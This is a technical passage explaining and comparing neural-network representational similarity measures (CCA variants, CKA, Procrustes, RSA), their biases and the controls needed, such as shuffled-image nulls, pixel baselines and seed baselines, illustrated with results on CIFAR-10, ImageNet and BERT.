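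Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues introduced, keeps all the directions but weights them. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variable of the first layer, meaning its weighted sum of units in the i-th pair, and let zⱼ be the responses of unit j. The weight is

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·zⱼ|

and the score is the weighted mean of the correlations, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. A direction that accounts for much of the first layer's activity counts for more. Morcos and colleagues tested this on artificial data with some shared and some unshared dimensions. As the unshared part grew, the plain mean fell steeply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA hardly moved.

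PWCCA takes its weights from the first layer only, so swapping the layers can change the score. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the correlations and the inner products in the weights turns PWCCA into linear regression, where the score is the share of the first layer's variance that the second layer can predict. Running that regression on one component at a time shows which components the second layer predicts well and which it doesn't. CKA, by contrast, uses the variances of both layers.

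Raghu and colleagues use three representations to illustrate a further problem with comparing layers of unequal width. A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 carry other useful information. CCA gives A and B the same correlations as A and C, although A captures everything useful in B and only a quarter of C. They propose removing the noise first, which reduces B to 50 dimensions and leaves C with 200. The SVCCA score is still 1 for both pairs because it divides by the smaller number of dimensions, so the experimenter can tell the two cases apart only by checking how many dimensions remain.

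*On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings* (May, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the eigenspace overlap score, which divides by the larger number instead. With the noise removed, the score is 1 for A and B and 0.25 for A and C.

| Measure | Components kept | Weighting | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | top k of each layer | equal | k |
| CCA | all | equal | smaller width |
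| SVCCA | enough for 99% of the variance | equal | smaller number kept |
| PWCCA | all | activity in the first layer | sum of the weights |
| Eigenspace overlap score | all | equal | larger width |

Dividing by the smaller width also raises the chance level. For mean squared CCA, the chance level becomes the larger width divided by n − 1, where n is the number of images. With 10,000 images, the expected score between a 4,096-unit layer and an unrelated layer that is no wider is about 0.41.

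The CCA measures did badly in the layer-matching test in which linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different seeds and matched each layer in one network to the layer in another with the highest similarity score. Mean squared CCA was right 10.6% of the time, SVCCA 9.9% and PWCCA 11.1%, while guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. None of the other SVCCA thresholds they tried revealed the layer structure. The CCA measures were right between 76% and 96% of the time in translation networks, where all the layers have the same width, so unequal widths may be part of the reason they failed in the convolutional networks.

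The test is a good reason not to use these measures to match layers. It's weaker evidence against using a small, fixed k to compare dominant structure, because neighbouring layers may well have nearly the same leading subspace, in which case a measure of that subspace should score them as similar.

### When there are more units than images

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map, because such a map changes the units but not the subspace they span. Kornblith and colleagues give a short proof that any measure with this invariance breaks down once there are at least as many units as images.

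Let X and Y be n × p activation matrices with p ≥ n, each with linearly independent rows.

1. Add p − n further rows to X, chosen so that all p rows are independent. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same to Y to get Y′.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This is a product of invertible matrices, so A is invertible.
3. By construction X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation say that XA = Y.
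4. A measure s that ignores invertible linear maps must satisfy s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for any third representation Z. Since XA = Y, it follows that s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centring makes the rows add up to zero, so they can't all be independent. It doesn't rescue the measure. The centred columns occupy a space with n − 1 dimensions, and the same argument applies within that space as soon as there are n − 1 independent units. The dog, wolf and car from the earlier sections show this with three images and two units. The first network's centred rows were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1), and the second network's were (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 0). The matrix

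A = [0.5 0.5; 0.5 −1.5]

(with a semicolon between its rows) turns the first set into the second exactly. The two clouds are identical under a measure that ignores A, even though the first network places the dog and wolf close together and the second further apart.

Each layer's columns span the whole centred image space, so the layers' subspaces are identical. Adding images helps, but a 4,096-unit layer needs at least 4,098 images before the score can vary at all, and many more before the chance level is low. AlexNet's flattened first layer, with 290,400 columns, would need more than 290,000.

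Truncation avoids the problem as long as k is well below n − 1. An invertible map can still change top-k overlap, because stretching some directions and shrinking others can change which ones are among the top k. Klabunde and colleagues accordingly list SVCCA as unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling but not by invertible linear maps in general. Stretching that leaves the top-k subspace in place does not affect the overlap.

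### Two opposite cases

Subspace overlap ignores how much variance each of the top k directions has, while CKA depends heavily on it, so one can be high when the other is low. Suppose the Gram matrices of two networks each have ten non-zero eigenvalues, one of 100 and nine of 10. The squared eigenvalues sum to 100² + 9 × 10² = 10,900 for each network, so the denominator of CKA is 10,900.

In case (a), the networks share the direction with eigenvalue 100, and all their other directions are orthogonal. Both might separate animals from vehicles along their widest direction and agree on nothing else. Only one pair of components contributes to the numerator of CKA:

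CKA = (100 × 100) / 10,900 = 0.92

One principal angle is 0 and nine are 90 degrees, so top-10 overlap is 1/10 = 0.10.

In case (b), both networks have the same ten directions but put the eigenvalue of 100 on different ones. One network might spread the images mostly by animal against vehicle and slightly by indoors against outdoors, while the other does the reverse. Each of these two directions contributes 100 × 10 = 1,000 to the numerator, and the eight others contribute 10 × 10 = 100 each:

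CKA = (1,000 + 1,000 + 800) / 10,900 = 0.26

The subspaces are identical, so top-10 overlap is 1.

| Measure | Case (a) | Case (b) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Overlap, k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap, k = 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Variance explained by linear regression | 0.53 | 1 |

At k = 1, overlap agrees with CKA in both cases. The two measures disagree only when overlap includes the smaller directions and counts them equally. From k = 2 to k = 9, overlap in case (a) is 1/k, whichever of the smaller directions we keep. In case (b) it has no definite value, because the nine smaller eigenvalues are tied and the score depends on which of their directions we keep.

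CKA is a better guide than subspace overlap to whether the same pictures lie far apart in both networks. In case (a) they mostly do, because the shared direction carries 100/190, or 53%, of the variance in each cloud. In case (b) a car and a dog photographed in the same room may be far apart in one network and fairly close in the other. "The same geometry" requires Gram matrices that match up to scale, so case (b) is far from meeting the definition despite its perfect overlap.

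Overlap is the better guide to whether both networks make the same set of distinctions available, however strongly each one is expressed. May and colleagues give this a precise meaning. If two representations have the same image-space components, then any output that a linear model can compute from one, another linear model can compute from the other, by using larger weights where the variance is smaller. They also prove a result for partial overlap. Suppose both representations have d dimensions, and the labels are a random combination of the first representation's components plus noise. Fitting a linear model by least squares to the second representation instead of the first then raises the expected squared error by

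(d/n) × (1 − overlap)

Raising the overlap from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore cuts the extra error to a fifth. The experiments used word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. When the task was to pick the better of two compressed versions, choosing by overlap led to as few as half the errors of the next best measure. The alternatives included the direct difference between Gram matrices, which, like CKA, gives the most weight to directions with high variance.

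The theorem assumes that the linear model can use weights of any size. A penalty on large weights, or a short training run, would favour the directions with high variance, so the two networks in case (b) would no longer be interchangeable. The result is also an average over random labels, so it may not hold for a particular task. In case (a), a classifier for animals and vehicles would work equally well on either network, although the overlap is only 0.10.

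## What can change a score without any change in what was learned

CKA and subspace overlap can give different results for the same two networks because they weight the components differently. Even a single measure can give them very different scores depending on how many images and which ones the experimenter uses, and on how wide the layers are. Some of these effects raise the scores of networks that have nothing in common, and others lower the scores of networks that classify images equally well.

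### Few images and many units

Two unrelated layers don't have a CKA of 0. Suppose that each layer has p units, and that their responses to n images are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is a sum of p squares, so it is close to p. The off-diagonal entries scatter around zero with a typical size of √p. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the off-diagonal products mostly cancel because they are negative as often as positive. The n diagonal products are all close to p², so they add up to np². The squared norm of each table is about np² + n²p, which gives

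CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p)

For two 4,096-unit layers, this is 0.80 with 1,000 images and 0.08 with 50,000.

Trained layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. If we shuffle the order of one network's images, each squared dot product between two components averages 1/(n − 1), as it did for subspace overlap. The average CKA after shuffling is therefore

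√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the two layers' participation ratios on those images. With 1,000 images and participation ratios of 60 to 300, the range that *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* reports for its stacked features, the null score is between 0.06 and 0.30. That is well below 0.80, but it's still large enough to distort a comparison between a narrow layer and a wide one.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the effect of widening only one of the layers. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. An approximation they quote from earlier statistical work implies that CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, although the matrices are unrelated.

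Their remedy is debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues added to an updated version of their paper. It sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero because comparing each image with itself inflates the score. In the dog, wolf and car example, the diagonal supplied 52 of the numerator's 92. Debiased CKA then centres the off-diagonal entries with slightly different divisors, subtracting from each entry its row total and column total, each divided by n − 2, and adding back the grand total divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Unrelated layers now score about 0 at any width. The score can also be negative, with a range of −1 to 1.

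Murphy and colleagues then compared two convolutional networks with recordings of human brain activity. Three people had viewed pictures from 720 categories in a scanner, and the analysis used one picture per category. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the recordings in the correct order than with the recordings shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the correct order. Only the debiased scores showed the pattern found in earlier research, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

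Brain recordings are noisy, so real agreement was small compared with the bias. Two image networks usually have much more in common, and debiasing will barely change a score of 0.95 computed from 10,000 images. Debiasing matters more for middling scores and for comparisons across layers of different widths.

### Shuffled images as the zero point

Debiasing corrects CKA only. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes a procedure, permutation calibration, that works for any similarity measure:

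1. Compute the score s with the images in the correct order.
2. Shuffle the order of one network's images and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st smallest as the threshold τ, so that about 5% of the scores lie above it.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.80, and 0.84 if the threshold is 0.08.

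The same procedure can correct for picking the best match among the 128 layer pairs of AlexNet and a sixteen-layer VGG. The experimenter applies each shuffle to every layer of one network, recomputes all 128 scores and keeps the highest, then uses these maxima to set the threshold. In a test on random data, the highest raw CKA rose as the number of layers grew from 2 to 128. Calibrating the maximum removed this rise, but calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not.

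This correction changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that networks develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, even when one network processes pictures and the other text. The retest used 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of networks, each pairing an image network with a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's rank by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, another measure of global geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

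Measures that compare which items are neighbours kept their trend after calibration. Mutual k-nearest neighbours counts how many of an image's 10 closest neighbours are the same in both networks. Its correlation with the ranking stayed near 0.85. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of layer width. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. The models' sets of neighbours became more alike, but the distances between those neighbours did not.

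None of these pairs had two image networks, so the retest doesn't measure how similar AlexNet and VGG are. Some similarity can also remain when a trend disappears. But the retest is a good reason to distrust any claim that larger image networks converge if the claim is based on a rise in raw CKA from narrow to wide networks.

Calibration by shuffling does not show where a relation came from, because shuffling destroys every link between the two sets of responses, including links that exist only because both networks received the same pictures. So two networks that have learned nothing can easily pass this test.

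### Similarity that was already in the pictures

Two photographs of a bird against a blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any early layer will place them close together. This can raise the similarity score between two networks regardless of what they learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using 20 CIFAR-10 images and the first layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to the weights of a pre-trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks, but only 0.95 between the pre-trained network and its fine-tuned copy.

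To remove this effect, they compute a Gram matrix K⁰ from the raw pixels and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's own Gram matrix:

K′ = K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

This value of α makes the remainder as small as possible. The remainder may have negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix can't have, so they drop those and rescale the rest before computing CKA. The corrected scores were 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the pre-trained and fine-tuned pair. Twenty images are too few to put much weight on the exact values, but the correction reversed the order of the two pairs.

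The effect of the subtraction is easy to work out if we ignore the adjustment for negative eigenvalues. If two networks score a and b with the pixels and c with each other, the corrected score is

(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If both networks score 0.9 with the pixels and 0.9 with each other, the corrected score is 0.47. If they instead score 0.81 with each other, the corrected score is 0, because the pixels account for all of their agreement.

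In a larger test from the same work, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 ResNet-18s trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks on the CIFAR-10 test images. With CKA, almost all the pairs did in the first two of the network's eight blocks of layers, but none did in the third or fourth. With corrected CKA, all of them did in the first four blocks. From the fifth block on, almost no pairs scored significantly higher with either version.

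The result also depends on how the random networks are made. In the preprint, Cui and colleagues made one set by adding noise to the trained weights and another by shuffling those weights within each layer. In the third block, uncorrected CKA separated every trained pair from the shuffled networks but none from the noisy ones. Researchers who use a random baseline should therefore describe how they produced its weights.

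The correction assumes that pixel similarity adds linearly to learned similarity. Cui and colleagues suspect that this holds less well in deep layers, which may be why the correction helps mostly in shallow ones. The correction can also remove some of the learned similarity. If both networks learned to group beach scenes, and beach scenes also have similar pixels, part of that agreement is removed too. Cui and colleagues add that ordinary CKA remains meaningful for networks trained and tested on a single dataset, where they expect it to lead to conclusions similar to those from the corrected version.

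Similarity that comes from the pixels still counts as shared geometry, but it is misleading to treat it as evidence that training led both networks to the same result.

### One image or one class can set the score

A few images can create a direction with so much variance that it dominates CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when someone copies a layer and moves some of its points a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

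ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/r² × √PR

Here ρ is the share of images that stay where they were, m is their mean activation vector, r² is the average squared distance of all images from the centre, and PR is the original layer's participation ratio.

After centring, moving one image is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction, so we can set ρ to 1/n for a single outlier. With 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 100 and an image that began at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is 0.001, so moving that one image can bring the score down almost to zero.

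A single image has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. If it moves along a direction the layer did not previously use, CKA falls to about 0.7 once the image has moved roughly 32 times the typical distance from the centre. If 1,000 of the 10,000 images move together, and they were not already offset as a group, moving about one typical distance lowers CKA by the same amount, so a shifted class is a much more realistic concern than a single outlier.

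Davari and colleagues tested both cases on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved a whole class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports the same drop in CKA in a test modeled on theirs, while an alternative score hardly changed.

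Rescaling can change the score even more without changing the computation. *Contravariance Theory* constructs two layers that produce identical outputs in the next layer but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), where M sets how strongly each layer stretches one part of its geometry relative to the other. At M = 10, the score is 0.20. Putting the units on a common scale and merging duplicates before the comparison brings CKA back to 1.

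Davari and colleagues also trained a network to reach chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs as they were. They raised or lowered the similarity between all layers, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also produced a grid of layer-by-layer scores in the shape of a Christmas tree. When they increased the similarity, the network moved a group of images from one class far away from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest.

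They don't claim that ordinary training does this, and they say that some of these transformations may not occur in many applications. However, there is evidence that a few images can dominate a normally trained network's representations. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied large networks in which many consecutive layers have nearly the same representation. These layers share a first principal component, which comes from a small group of images with similar simple statistics. Networks with different seeds can have different dominant images, and then their first components are very dissimilar. Two large networks might therefore get a low similarity score even if they arrange most of the other images in much the same way.

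A practical check is to find the images that contribute most to the CKA numerator and recompute the score without them. There is no firm rule for how many to remove. The two scores also measure different things, because the dominant images do account for much of the variance in these layers.

Shifting a class changes its distances to all the other classes. This is a real change in large-scale geometry, so a lower CKA score is correct, but it doesn't mean that the network can no longer tell the classes apart.

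### Components that CKA hardly counts

Conversely, a score can stay high while useful information disappears. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took a layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they compared the reduced layer with the original. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on the reduced layer to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

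| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

These results are for the last layer, which has 768 units, so the loss showed up in CKA only when about 23 components were left. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

PWCCA did best on this test but failed another. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of a second model trained from a different seed. Measured with PWCCA, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own model. With CKA, the seventh layer of the second model could be distinguished from layers 4 and 10 of the first. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the seed matters more than depth or much less, depending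 on the measure.

The Procrustes distance fell between the two in both tests. It rotates one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared gaps that remain. With both activation matrices scaled to a norm of 1, it equals

2 − 2‖YᵀX‖*

where the starred norm is the sum of the singular values. CKA uses the sum of their squares, which gives the largest ones more influence. In the earlier case (a), where two networks share only their widest direction, CKA is 0.92 and the Procrustes distance is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2. In case (b), where they share all ten directions but weight them differently, CKA is 0.26 and the distance is 0.49. The two measures therefore rank the cases in opposite orders.

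Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark from 30,480 examples, covering both BERT and small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They tested whether larger differences between representations, according to each measure, went with larger differences in what the networks or their layers could do. The Procrustes distance did consistently well. CKA did poorly on tests involving deleted components, and the CCA measures did poorly on tests involving layer depth. On one set of models, no measure did better than chance at predicting accuracy on unusual data.

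The deletion test used a text model, and useful information may be distributed differently in an image layer. Like the earlier finding by Csiszárik and colleagues, the result is evidence against using CKA to test for shared information, but not against using it to measure dominant structure.

### Agreement about categories

Most image sets in these experiments consist of labelled classes, and networks trained to classify them will separate the classes. This separation alone can produce a high score. Suppose two networks process 1,000 images, 100 from each of 10 classes. The class averages differ along nine directions, each with an eigenvalue of 20, and images of the same class differ along 180 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 1. Half of the variance is then between classes and half within them.

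CKA is about 0.96 if the networks have the same class directions but unrelated arrangements within each class. One network might group dogs by breed and the other by pose, and this difference would barely lower the score.

The usual shuffle mixes all 1,000 images, which destroys the class structure as well as the pairing of individual images. The null score is then only 0.03, so a score of 0.96 looks impressive, but this comparison can't show whether class structure alone explains it. If the experimenter shuffles images only within their own class, swapping dogs with other dogs, the null score is also 0.96. The observed score then provides no evidence that the networks agree about individual images.

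*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* similarly notes that its method's guarantees hold only if any two images could be swapped, so when images are grouped, the shuffles must preserve the groups. Another option is to subtract each class's average response in both networks and compute CKA on what is left. In the example, this would give a score close to the chance level of 0.18. This score measures agreement within classes, but the subtraction removes most of the dominant structure, so the score should be reported alongside the ordinary one, not in place of it.

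### A different set of images

Once there are enough images, adding more from the same collection has little effect on linear CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested this with 1 to 40 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most versions of CKA were stable by 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. Across 500 random subsets of that size, linear CKA remained stable for every pair of networks. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images, because it depends on close neighbours and so on which images are sampled.

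This stability applies to new samples from one collection, but CKA was less reliable across different collections in a test by Cui and colleagues. They added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of a pre-trained ResNet-18 and checked whether the noisier networks scored as less similar to the original. With different images of the same kind, CKA put neighbouring noise levels in the right order, by a significant margin, in 65% of cases. With images from 19 differently corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, this fell to 18%. Correcting CKA for pixel similarity raised the figures to 80% and 29%.

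This problem can easily arise in studies of fine-tuning. A researcher might compare a pre-trained network with one copy fine-tuned on photographs and another fine-tuned on sketches, using photographs for the first score and sketches for the second. If the second score is higher, that copy may have changed less, or the sketches may have a stronger similarity structure than the photographs. In an extreme case, Cui and colleagues found that CKA was misleadingly high for a copy of a language model fine-tuned on Russian because the calculation used Russian text. The researcher should compute both scores on the same images, then repeat the comparison on another set.

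### Controls for a sound comparison

No single correction covers all of these effects, so an experimenter comparing the four AlexNet and VGG networks would need several reference scores, all computed from the same layers and images as the main result.

| Control | How to obtain it | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Null score | Shuffle one network's images many times, repeating any search over layers | real relations from the effects of width, sample size and selection |
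| Within-class null score | Shuffle images only within their classes | agreement on single images from agreement on categories |
| Pixel baseline | Compare each layer with the raw pixels | learned similarity from similarity in the inputs |
| Untrained networks | Compare the same designs at their random starting weights | effects of training from effects of architecture and inputs |
| Seed baseline | Compare from-scratch networks of the same design with different seeds | effects of pre-training or design from ordinary variation |
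| Several image sets | Repeat everything on other collections | general agreement from agreement on one kind of picture |

Suppose that a pre-trained AlexNet and a from-scratch AlexNet have a CKA of 0.80. If the null score is 0.10, the networks are clearly related. But if two untrained AlexNets score 0.60, much of that relation may not depend on training. We can't call the 0.20 difference the learned part, because CKA is a cosine and its values don't add.

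The seed baseline matters most for judging the effect of pre-training. A score of 0.80 between a pre-trained and a from-scratch AlexNet is as high as one could reasonably expect if from-scratch AlexNets with different seeds score between 0.78 and 0.86 with one another, but it indicates a substantial difference if they all score between 0.94 and 0.96. Two seeds give only one baseline score, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the experimenter should train at least three or four networks of each design.

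## Networks that differ only in their random start

Published baseline similarity scores for networks that differ only in their random seed range from nearly 1 to less than 0.5, even among small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Much of this spread comes from the choice of similarity measure, but the layer, its width and the test images also affect the score.

### Matching components and matching layers

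Kornblith and colleagues coloured each CIFAR-10 test image by its position on the first two principal components of an intermediate layer in one network. They then plotted the same images on the first two components of the same layer in a second network with the same design but different starting weights. The two arrangements looked alike, so images that were close together along the directions of greatest variance in one network tended to be close together in the other.

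That plot covers two components of one pair of networks. The layer-matching test, partly reported earlier, used ten copies of a small VGG-like network with 16 to 64 filters per layer. The copies had an average accuracy of 89.4%.

| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
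| CKA with an RBF kernel, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Linear CKA differs from linear HSIC only in dividing by the norms of the two Gram matrices, so this division accounts for the gap between HSIC's 22% and CKA's 99%.

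The 99.3% result measures how often the correct layer scored higher than every other candidate, not how similar the matched layers are. A layer with a CKA of 0.6 would be matched correctly if the others scored 0.5. The test shows that layers develop in the same order in networks with different seeds. *Contravariance Theory* cites 2025 work by Kapoor and colleagues in which this order also held under stricter measures than linear regression.

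### About ten shared dimensions

Kornblith and colleagues tested which components the networks share by multiplying each eigenvector uᵢ of one network's Gram matrix K by the other network's Gram matrix L. Multiplying uᵢ by K only scales it by its eigenvalue λᵢ. If the second network has the same geometry, L scales uᵢ by the same amount without changing its direction. For each component, they therefore compared the length ‖Luᵢ‖ with λᵢ and measured the cosine of the angle between uᵢ and Luᵢ.

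These numbers break the CKA score down by component, because

⟨K, L⟩ = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ·Luᵢ)

and uᵢ·Luᵢ is the length multiplied by the cosine. In the earlier case (a), where two networks shared one direction with an eigenvalue of 100 and nothing else, L would stretch u₁ by 100 and reduce the other nine eigenvectors to zero. In case (b), where the networks shared all ten directions but weighted them differently, L would turn none of them but would stretch two by the wrong amount.

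The trained networks resembled case (a), but with several shared directions. The two matrices acted similarly on the components with large eigenvalues, but this agreement covered far fewer dimensions than the layer had. In the penultimate layer, which averages each map and has 64 units, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10 (ten). If ten directions matched perfectly and the other 54 did not match at all, mean squared CCA would be 10/64, or about 0.16, while CKA could still be close to 1.

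The networks may share the directions that separate the classes. The averages of ten classes span at most nine dimensions after centring, which is close to "about ten". But a similar number of dimensions doesn't show that the directions are the same. Measuring the overlap between the shared subspace and the one that the class averages span would test this directly.

### Differences that grow with depth

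In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) emphasised how much networks with different seeds differ. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights and keeping even the order of the training images the same. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 84.4% to 85.9%.

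The study compared each layer with RSA, using 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten classes. Its score, representational consistency, is the squared correlation between two networks' tables of distances. The study repeated the experiment with a seven-layer design, All-CNN-7, and with ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet and tested on larger images from the same ten classes.

Consistency was high in the first layer and fell with depth. The table gives the scores for deeper layers, with approximate unsquared correlations in the last column.

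| Network and layer | Items compared | Distance | Consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C, last layer | single images | correlation | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| All-CNN-C, last layer | single images | Euclidean | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| All-CNN-C, last layer | class averages | correlation | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All-CNN-C, last layer | class averages | Euclidean | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All-CNN-7, lowest value | single images | correlation | 0.71 | 0.84 |
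| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | single images | correlation | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| AlexNet, penultimate layer | single images | correlation | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Some of the contrast with CKA comes from the measure. CKA is an unsquared cosine, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Correlation distance, the usual choice in this field, is one minus the correlation between the responses to two images, so it ignores overall response strength. Euclidean distance includes response strength, which is fairly similar across the networks, and Mehrer and colleagues think this partly explains the higher scores.

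All-CNN-C's architecture may also exaggerate the disagreement. Its last convolutional layer has one map per class, and the network averages each map to get that class's score. Training therefore constrains the averages directly but leaves more freedom in how the responses vary across positions, and the distances include that variation. Agreement doesn't always decline steadily with depth. In AlexNet, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer and had partly recovered by the penultimate layer.

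The scores for class averages support the interpretation of the ten shared dimensions. Networks with different seeds arrange the classes in nearly the same way, but their arrangements of individual images differ more. Averaging alone could increase the similarity, so Mehrer and colleagues also averaged images assigned to classes at random. Those averages were significantly less consistent across networks than the true class averages.

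The later layers of All-CNN-C resembled neighbouring layers in their own network more than the corresponding layers in another network. This is compatible with the layer-matching result, because that test compared layers only between networks.

After the first pass through the training data, agreement was high in how the networks' last layers arranged individual images. It then fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. The early agreement is poor evidence of convergence because a barely trained network still reflects similarities among the pixels.

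Dropout, which switches off random units during training, partly reversed this. With a dropout rate of 0.6, consistency in the last layer rose from 44% to 65%. At 0.8, even the class averages agreed less than without dropout.

### High CKA and low CCA for the same pairs

The choice of measure matters even more in *Transferred Discrepancy* (2020). Feng, Zhai and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 images, but merged the ten classes into five groups (cats with dogs, for example) or two (animals and vehicles). They then froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on each to distinguish all ten original classes. They report differences, which are subtracted from 1 in the table to give similarities.

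| Pair | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA | Test images on which the ten-class predictions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, two groups | 0.96 | 0.31 | 37% |
| ResNet-32, five groups | 0.92 | 0.30 | 21% |
| VGG-13, five groups | 0.96 | 0.26 | 38% |
| VGG-16, five groups | 0.96 | 0.22 | 46% |
| VGG-19, five groups | 0.95 | 0.20 | 38% |

The networks in each pair look nearly the same under CKA but seem to have little in common under CCA. Feng and colleagues looked at the individual canonical correlations between two ResNet-32s trained on the ordinary ten classes. Only a small fraction were above 0.6, most were small, and some were close to zero. The many weak correlations lower the CCA average, but they hardly affect CKA if the corresponding directions carry little of the variance.

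The earlier invented example with ten classes shows a similar gap between CKA and CCA. The two networks shared nine class directions but none of the 180 directions within classes, and CKA was 0.96. If the squared correlations for the unrelated directions average 0.18 by chance, mean squared CCA is (9 + 180 × 0.18)/189, or 0.22.

The networks share the dominant part of their representations but differ in the rest, which also explains the last column. When the new classifiers only had to sort images into the groups used in training, their predictions differed on 1.6% of images for the two-group pair and 4.4% for the five-group pair. Telling a cat from a dog requires distinctions the networks were never trained to make, and they evidently represent these differently. Training on two groups gave the ResNet-32 pair a higher CKA than training on five, but also more disagreement over the ten classes.

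Unlike the networks in the invented example, real networks also agree to some extent about images within a class. When Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each CIFAR-10 class for a set of more accurate networks, the average scores were similar to those for all images together. Mehrer and colleagues likewise found that consistency for distances within classes declined about as much as consistency for all distances, so it did not vanish.

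This may be because the class directions also spread out the images within a class. If a cat that looks like a dog lies closer to the dogs in both networks, the shared class directions will make the arrangement of cats somewhat similar in the two networks. If this explanation is right, the shared part is a small set of directions that position every image, not just the ten class averages. Comparing the within-class arrangements before and after removing the class directions would test this.

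### Why there is no single baseline

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several widths and found that CKA similarity between networks with different seeds approached 1 as the layers widened. This similarity levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Networks of the same width were generally more similar to one another than to the widest networks in the experiment.

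Ordinary CKA also rises with width when two layers are unrelated, so this bias may account for some of the increase. But Feng and colleagues found that wider networks also agreed more in their predictions. When they made ResNet-32 ten times wider, CKA rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and the share of images on which the networks' ten-class predictions differed fell from 21% to 15%.

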